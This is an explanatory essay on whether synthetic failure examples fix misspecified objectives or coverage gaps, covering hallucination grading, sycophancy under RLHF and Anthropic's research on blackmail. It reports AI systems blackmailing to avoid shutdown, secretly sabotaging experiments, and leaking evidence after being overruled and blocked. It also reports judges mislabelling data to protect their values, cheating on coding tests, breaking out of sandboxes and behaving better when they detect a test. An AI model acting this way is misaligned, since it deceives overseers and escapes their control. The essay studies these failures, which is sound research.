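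Suppose a developer had recorded a thousand of these laps, labelled them as failures and fine-tuned the agent to avoid them. When training on the score resumed, the agent would at first have stayed out of the lagoon. But whenever it happened to try circling again, it would have earned more points than by racing, so the training would have brought the habit back.

A permanent penalty for circling in the lagoon would have kept the agent out, but the agent still might not have raced. If finishing is worth 100 points, the lagoon 120 and some other cluster of targets 110, the penalised agent scores most by moving to the other cluster. The developer would have to find and penalise every trick worth more than 100 points before finishing became the best policy.

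The same recordings could help more if the developer used them to train a reward model and then replaced the game's score with that model's scores. OpenAI proposed similar remedies that also change what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent could imitate human players, or people could judge its runs, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

### Why pretrained models make things up

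In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the confident falsehoods of language models to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. They prove that a model trained this way will produce errors even if the corpus contains none.

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the possible ones. Any language model can serve as a judge on this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

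err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_judge is the share of test items that it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability could lower its loss just by rescaling their probabilities.

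For the birthday of someone who never appears in the corpus, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. That is correct for every error but wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_judge is 0.5. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero and the lower bound on the model's error rate is 99.73%. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

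For arbitrary facts of this kind, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that is true of 20% of birthdays, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the corpus mentions over and over. (The detection theorems discussed earlier concern what a learner could ever work out, whereas this bound concerns how often a model trained on a finite corpus will err.)

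The result holds even for a corpus that already contains many "I don't know" replies, so adding them doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose the people in the corpus answer 80% of birthday questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. A model that fits this text well will also answer about 80% of the time, including when the birthday was not in its training data. The replies in the corpus depend on what the writers knew, which differs from what the model can answer correctly. A useful "I don't know" example has to use a question that this particular model can't answer.

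A perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would make no false statements, so pretraining has a coverage gap rather than a wrong objective by the test of unlimited data. The second stage has a different problem.

### Grading that pays for guesses

After pretraining, developers try to reduce hallucination, but they mostly judge models by the share of questions answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth, which uses a ten-point scale, that response could score lower than an answer containing some false statements. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

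Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and can guess the rest with 10% accuracy. By guessing, it gets another 4% of the questions right and the remaining 36% wrong.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 point | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 3 points | −0.44 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident. A threshold of 0.75 gives the 3-point penalty in the last row. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this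 threshold as 2, a slip that the later version corrects.)

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise benchmark scores indirectly, by choosing the data, architectures and algorithms that score best. In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, as in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model is trained directly on the checker's score. If the checker marks "I don't know" as wrong, guessing also has a higher expected reward than abstaining in this setting.

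Later training can undo the effect of added "I don't know" examples if its grading rewards guessing. Let *q* be the probability that the model guesses on a question where its guesses are right 10% of the time. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the expected reward is 0.10*q*. Training in small steps raises the log-odds of guessing at a rate proportional to 0.10 × *q*(1 − *q*), which is positive for any *q* between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples cuts *q* from 90% to 5%, later training under the old grading starts from a lower *q* but still raises it.

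Guessing may return slowly at first, because a model that rarely guesses is rarely rewarded for it. If it never guesses, training has no guesses to reinforce, so the repair can survive a short period of further training and look permanent. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, each guess would have an expected reward of 0.10 − 2.70 = −2.60, and the same training would make guessing rarer.

### What happened when researchers changed the grading

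The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size in a real model. A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested both on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told always to guess |
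|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappeared once both models were instructed to guess. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, and had scored lower only because it left some unanswered.

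The same paper tested whether a simple safeguard would improve scores under each kind of grading. The model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but it also lowered their accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. When the question stated that wrong answers would be penalised, with a threshold of 0.5, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and raised the other three models' scores as well.

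The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. These experiments changed how finished models were graded. The result supports the claim about what developers have reason to adopt, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if it were trained with the new grading.

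Smaller models hardly respond to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the option to abstain, regardless of the penalty for a mistake.

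Moon also tried to teach the rule by example, using 2,276 trivia questions. The target was to answer only when the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, which was either 0.5 or 0.9. At the untrained threshold of 0.75, the fine-tuned OLMo 3 model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%, so undoing the abstention took no further training. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, whose score at 0.75 rose from below the score for always abstaining to above it, so the failure on OLMo doesn't show that such training can't work.

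Changing the reward during training is a more direct test, and Moon summarises several attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models did better than one whose answers were filtered by an external confidence threshold. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Another team found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can produce a model that always abstains. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that can't yet tell its knowledge from its guesses loses points by answering.

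These results suggest that changing the reward changes a model's behaviour, but that the model needs a usable estimate of its own confidence before it can learn from the new reward when to answer.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025) rejects the idea that models guess because training rewards guessing. It argues that a language model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can alter only the style of what it generates. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more likely. Whether or not that counts as a choice, GPT-5-mini avoided many false answers by declining 63% of the questions in the test above.

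Others consider hallucination mathematically unavoidable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all computable models and define a "true" function that differs from each model's output on at least one input, so every model on the list hallucinates somewhere. They count any output that differs from the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which ordinary grading also marks wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program wouldn't be very useful, but it shows that the theorem's result depends on how abstention is counted.

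A more serious difficulty is that some wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% confident in a popular myth will state it when the confidence threshold is 0.75, and lose 3 points each time. The model lacks information in this case, so examples that label the myth as false would help.

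The causal claim also needs better evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests preregistered predictions by comparing open models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A simple preference model based only on surface features of citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

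All of this fits a reward for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The models may instead have been following the instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

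Moon's figures are also mixed. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points while accuracy barely changed, but scores under the stated penalty rule improved.

### Sycophancy as a gap in the data

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reduced it in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They took claims with known answers from public datasets and added an invented user with an opinion about each claim. The opinion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but the target answer was always the true one. The examples are synthetic failure situations because they pair an opinion the model might wrongly agree with and the correct response. After a short round of fine-tuning on them, the models were less likely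 to follow users' opinions on new prompts.

Wei and colleagues kept only claims that the model could already classify correctly when no opinion was attached. As with "I don't know" examples, this filter matters because an example can't train the model to favor what it has learned over the user's view if the model can't tell whether the claim is true.

Their models had learned from instructions with reference answers, without a reward model based on human preferences. That objective does not reward agreeing with a false claim. The earlier training data probably had few examples where the user's opinion differed from the truth, just as the original CoinRun levels never placed the coin away from the end wall. If so, adding such examples is the right fix.

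### Sycophancy as a reward

Preference training can give a model an incentive to agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model for these preferences sometimes made it agree with the user at the expense of truth.

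In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. To limit the harm quickly, OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

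Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. Training usually maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(*b* × reward),

where a larger *b* means stronger optimisation. Suppose that synthetic examples have cut a model's agreement with false beliefs from 60% to 10%, and that the reward model then scores agreeing replies 2 points above corrections. With *b* = 1, preference training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and agreement climbs back to 45%. With *b* = 2 it reaches 86%. The synthetic examples still did some good, since without them the figures would have been 92% and 99%. But they changed only the starting probability, and the reward goes on pushing the other way.

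To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When a program then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, giving it more replies to choose from made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The replies came from models instructed to agree or to correct, so natural replies might score differently. Still, the test shows that the same reward model can discourage sycophancy on most prompts and encourage it on a large minority.

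An average reward can also hide a problem that appears only under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 6 because they are exceptionally charming. The average reward for agreement is only 0.06. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, mild optimisation with *b* = 0.5 lowers agreement to 42%, but *b* = 1 raises it to 65%, because the exponential weights the charming replies so heavily. A developer who tested the model after light training would conclude that the reward favoured honesty.

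Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In this example, with *b* = 1, it is 0.61 points for each agreeing reply, which returns agreement to 50%. The penalty only preserves the starting level, so it would work well alongside synthetic examples like Wei's, which lower that level. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a trained model, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by using a simpler version to choose among several replies. Any such penalty needs a detector of agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

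### Can enough negatives change the objective?

When a reward is learned from examples, as with the backflip comparisons, the examples define the objective, so adding correctly labelled negatives to the reward model's training data is one way to change the objective. Using the same negatives only to fine-tune the language model leaves the reward unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can shift the reward from one to the other. Suppose raters made 100 such comparisons for one kind of prompt and preferred the agreeing reply in 60 of them. The standard method of fitting a reward model would then score the agreeing reply higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. Adding 20 synthetic pairs with the correction labelled as the better reply would make the count 60 to 60 and remove the advantage. Adding more than 20 would give the correction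 the higher reward.

Those 20 pairs would soon be too few in a product that keeps collecting feedback. After another 1,000 comparisons with the same 60–40 split, the developer would need 220 synthetic pairs in total to balance the data. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because people are likely to prefer answers that share their mistaken beliefs. They have not tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are an especially bad source of feedback. Having someone else rate the replies would then address the cause of the bias, whereas synthetic pairs would only offset its effect.

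A reward model needs broad coverage in its training data as much as any other learner does. Users often imply a belief without stating it, as in "Why do so-called experts lie about climate change?" A reward model trained on synthetic corrections that only follow the words "I think the answer is" may go on rewarding agreement with such questions, and optimisation will exploit those cases. The synthetic pairs also need to include users who are right. Otherwise the easiest pattern to learn is contradicting everyone, which is over-correction.

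Even perfect labels may leave part of the objective unspecified. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, the model should guess whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If an abstention is worth 0.9, it should answer only above 90%. Both sets of values give the same ranking, so preference pairs that always follow the ranking can't be used to distinguish them. With such consistent pairs, the standard loss keeps falling as the gaps between the rewards grow, and the final gaps depend on incidental choices such as when training stops. Someone still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is and put that number into the reward.

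## Did training Claude on invented ethical dilemmas remove the behaviour or only the test failures?

A model can flatter users because its training data lacked counterexamples or because its reward favoured flattery. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to work out which kind of problem caused a more alarming failure, blackmail. In a fictional scenario used in a 2025 test, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other developers also resorted to blackmail. Later tests gave models the chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame someone for a crime.

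The research report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced these failures. The researchers studied their own employer's models, using private training data and mostly in-house tests, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded such conduct by accident.
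- Other training, such as training to write code, might have taught habits that carried over badly.
- The safety training might have had a gap. In a situation it didn't cover, the model would fall back on what it had learned from predicting internet text, which includes plenty of stories about AIs that turn on people.

The first would be a misspecified objective and the third a coverage gap, while the second could be either.

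Anthropic's researchers now think the failures came largely from gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own, using email and other software tools. On a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude", which suggests that the safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's idea of AIs in general. Better safety data reduced the failures, and so did adding documents about well-behaved AIs while keeping the rest of the training the same. The failures did not return during further reinforcement learning, and they became a little rarer even in a baseline model that had received none of the new data.

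That last result counts against the first explanation, because a reward that favoured blackmail should have made it more common. It is only weak evidence about the second, because Kutasov and colleagues ran this reinforcement learning only on tasks that target harmlessness and left out the coding and other tasks that would be the cause under that explanation. The success of the remedy doesn't identify the cause either, since synthetic examples can also offset a bad reward for a while. A gap in the safety training is the most likely explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from other training.

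One failed attempt by Kutasov and colleagues also makes the first and third explanations harder to separate. They used Claude's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, to select good responses to dilemmas like those in the tests. The selected data worked worse than data chosen by a language model with a simple instruction. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying proper conduct in these settings. The reward model therefore seems to have had a coverage gap too. For a model trained on its scores, such a gap acts as a wrong objective, as it would have with the CoinRun critic.

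### Right actions without reasons

In their main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model then responded to the scenarios, and a judge model discarded any response in which it chose the unethical option. The remaining transcripts paired synthetic failure situations with the right action, but training on about 10,000 of them cut the failure rate only to 15%.

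The team got much better results by changing how the model generated its responses. They added an instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted it before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its reasons more in the new ones. In one of the original responses, an AI that inspects damaged boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its answer on repair schedules and safety records and rules out sabotage in a sentence or two. In one of the new responses, an AI under pressure to alter performance data explains that this would be falsification, calls the performance measure unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

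| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Failures on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None of the new data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasoning about values (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the prompts | 2% |
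| Advice, without the step that rewrites the responses | 19% |

The weak result for the filtered responses is less surprising because the model wrote them itself, and they mostly showed it conduct it already usually produced. The filter added only a yes-or-no judgement about each response, while the added instructions brought in principles from outside. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This is plausible, but the instructions may also have changed the tone and caution of the responses, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

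In the advice data, the person talking to Claude faces the dilemma. For instance, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why the grid's own staff should decide, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no tools to misuse. Yet training on this data led to test results as good as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size.

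To produce the advice data, Claude invented scenarios from principles in its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It rewrote the users' messages to sound more natural and drafted replies. A fresh copy of Claude then compared each reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Leaving out the rewriting of the messages made no clear difference, but leaving out the rewriting of the replies removed nearly all the benefit. Rewriting the replies can't have helped merely by introducing the constitution, because the instructions for the first drafts already included an excerpt from it. The quality of the reply evidently matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show why.

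### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some documents discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, many of them in situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Training on a large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These experiments had a different starting point from those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

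The stories seem to have helped in their own right, since adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitutional documents also lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, with the models that started out better staying ahead.

A much simpler change also helped. The team added varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to ordinary safety training conversations, leaving the users' messages unchanged. During reinforcement learning on these conversations, test performance improved slightly faster. This supports the idea of a coverage gap, because the change made the training inputs more like those an agent receives without adding any examples of blackmail.

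### A real gap, filled too narrowly

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in a test can make the test less useful without making the model much safer. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 30 kinds of situation, and the tests cover three of them. If training cuts the rate in those three to 1%, the measured rate is 1%, but the average over all 30 is still 18.1%. The tests can then no longer detect the remaining misbehaviour or show whether some other change reduces it.

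To check whether the behaviour itself had changed, Anthropic used an older version of its automated assessment, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misconduct in a wide range of simulated situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reports that training on test-like scenarios sharply reduced blackmail but did not improve results on this assessment.

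A developer can correctly diagnose a coverage gap and still fill only a small part of it. This happened in the maze experiments, where agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese appeared across a fairly large area during training. Thousands of scenarios about shutdowns and compromising emails can teach a model just to refuse when it meets that combination. Training examples with advice about power grids or copyright disputes share none of those details, so the model has to learn something more general from them to improve on the tests.

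Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails, but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained on advice instead. This fits their account, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

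### Learning what a test looks like

A model that trains on staged dilemmas may also learn to recognise them, much as a judge trained on planted bugs may learn to recognise signs of editing. Anthropic's 2025 safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, found that the model acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. On a separate set of 100 dilemmas very similar to its training scenarios, it never misbehaved, but it said in more than 80% of its responses that it might be in a test.

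Anthropic's researchers tested whether this suspicion affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them one at a time. The model then mentioned tests less often, and with some patterns suppressed it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the dilemmas. Suppressing random patterns caused no misbehaviour. Sonnet 4 normally misbehaved in about 11% of these dilemmas, so in the worst case most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

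Sonnet 4.5 did better on the other tests. On research sabotage, suppressing its recognition of the test raised its failure rate from zero to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Recognition therefore explains some of the improvement, but how much depends on the test. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that noticing a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient.

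Outside testers also saw better conduct and more suspicion of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. This version mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Training had apparently made the model voice suspicion more readily without making it more accurate, because it did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use.

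Counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test would miss part of the effect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for finding words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say later. When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, these words included "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the internal activity linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

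Dropping the test-like scenarios from training did not remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports that an early version of the model, trained without any such scenarios, voiced less suspicion, but the suspicion grew during training and ended up at about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thinks that teaching the model to consider the motives behind a request, which was part of the remedy, may have encouraged it to think of tests. Suppressing the relevant patterns affected Opus 4.5's conduct less than Sonnet 4.5's, though. Blackmail rose slightly, and sabotage and framing did not change. The methods differed somewhat, so the comparison is only approximate.

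*Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This headline result is less impressive because Haiku 4.5 so often recognised the scenarios in the test suite. Anthropic withheld the full results for that reason, and said in a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

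OpenAI's models have shown a similar effect. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained two of them, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions. After training, o4-mini mentioned being tested in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. When the researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

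### OpenAI's test of training documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is less encouraging about synthetic documents. OpenAI made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and acts well, the second on the same number in which it acts badly, and the third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

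On multiple-choice questions close to the content of the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In chat tests less similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did not consistently outperform the one trained on bad examples, and on one test of concern for people's well-being the copy trained on bad examples did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

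On blackmail, one of the exceptions, the good documents beat the bad ones, which agrees with Anthropic's finding. But both sets did at least as well as no documents on every chat test, and OpenAI reports a substantial benefit on blackmail. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to a model, whatever the AI in the document does. Kutasov and colleagues compared their documents with no documents but didn't test a set about badly behaved AIs, so they can't rule out that this effect explains part of their own gain.

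The two results may still be compatible. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, and further training had the model respond as that character. OpenAI used general stories about AIs and deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and says that other documents, or more of them, might work better. For now, the evidence that such documents help is strongest for blackmail, and developers have less reason to expect them to improve an agent's conduct in general.

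### Failures that the blackmail test misses

In mid-2026, Lynch and colleagues searched simulated workplaces for agent misbehaviour other than blackmail. In one scenario, a model objects to an experiment it has to run on another AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models did so secretly, but Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 runs and then told the team.

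In another simulation, Opus 4.5 found that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers reviewed its complaint and told it to drop the matter. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Opus 4.5 then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question about it, which she posted in a channel shared with researchers at other labs. The model's concern was legitimate, but it had gone well beyond raising the issue or refusing to take part.

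In the failure most relevant to synthetic negatives, Claude models acted as judges. Lynch and colleagues gave them 18 transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judges were asked only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would become negative training examples, and 3.3% of the time when told that those labelled "compliant" would. The judges sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a truthful label would train away behaviour they considered right.

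A stricter definition of compliance raised Opus 4.8's accuracy to 92.2%. Letting the judges decline also helped, but under the original definition Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. A developer who uses a model to label failures should therefore not tell it how the labels will affect training, and have people check a sample of the labels.

In all three simulations, the Claude models acted for ethical reasons, so training them to reason about ethics may have encouraged them to overstep. That can't fully explain the unauthorised interventions, because GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 intervened about as often as Opus 4.5. The study also can't show whether the new training made misconduct rarer overall, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and didn't include the Claude 4 models for comparison. Their results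 do show that a near-zero blackmail rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave in other difficult situations.

Some failures may need a different remedy. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. More stories about honest AIs would not change a reward for passing the tests, however the model does it. On coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible to solve honestly, Opus 4.5 cheated 55% of the time, and 35% when instructed not to.

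By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November it reported a large improvement in behaviour on tasks that mostly couldn't be solved without breaking out of a restricted test environment. Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

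## How can one tell which problem one has, and whether the fix worked?

A developer first has to find out whether invented failures can solve the problem at all, and then has to test for more than the failure the fix was aimed at, as the blackmail tests showed. Models that match pictures to captions are a good example because researchers have tried this kind of fix on them for years and have kept finding new ways to check it.

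The best-known model for matching images with captions is OpenAI's CLIP (2021). One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a perfect match scores 1. Image search engines and image generators build on CLIP, but it handles word order badly. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested whether it could choose correctly between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

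### Score the failure under the current objective

As a first step, which requires no training, the developer collects pairs of behaviours in the same situation, one right and one a failure, and scores both exactly as training would. If the failure scores higher, as it did for the boat that circled the lagoon, more data of the same kind will not help. The developer has to change the reward, the grading or the labels before new examples are worth making.

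The comparison should use average scores, since a single wrong guess may score no worse than "I don't know" even where guessing scores higher on average. A tie is also a warning. The video scorer's target, for example, gave the same score to a safe run with the lid and a collision.

If the reward model was learned from human judgements, the developer should also check those judgements. If the raters ranked the two behaviours correctly and the reward model does not, its training data probably have a gap. If the raters preferred the failure, as they sometimes do with flattery, collecting more of their ratings won't help.

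CLIP's objective uses the match scores for all *N* × *N* pairings of the *N* images and their *N* captions in a batch. For each image the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption among the *N* in the batch. (A matching loss covers the choice of image for each caption.) A model that ignores word order gives both horse captions the same score. This does not raise the loss if the swapped caption is not in the batch. If it is, *p* is at most one half, so the loss for that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

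So the objective does favour the right behaviour, but only in batches that contain the near miss, and ordinary captions rarely supply one. Word order matters little without near misses. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image-search tests, most models found the right picture almost as often as before. This points to a coverage gap.

The researchers filled this gap by adding a copy of each caption with words swapped to the batch as a wrong answer, along with some very similar images. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations such as the one between the horse and the grass, up from 63%, and 71% on matching properties to objects, up from 62%. Its score for picking the correctly ordered caption from five rose from 46% to 86%. Its performance on five ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

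### Train on a small dose of failures

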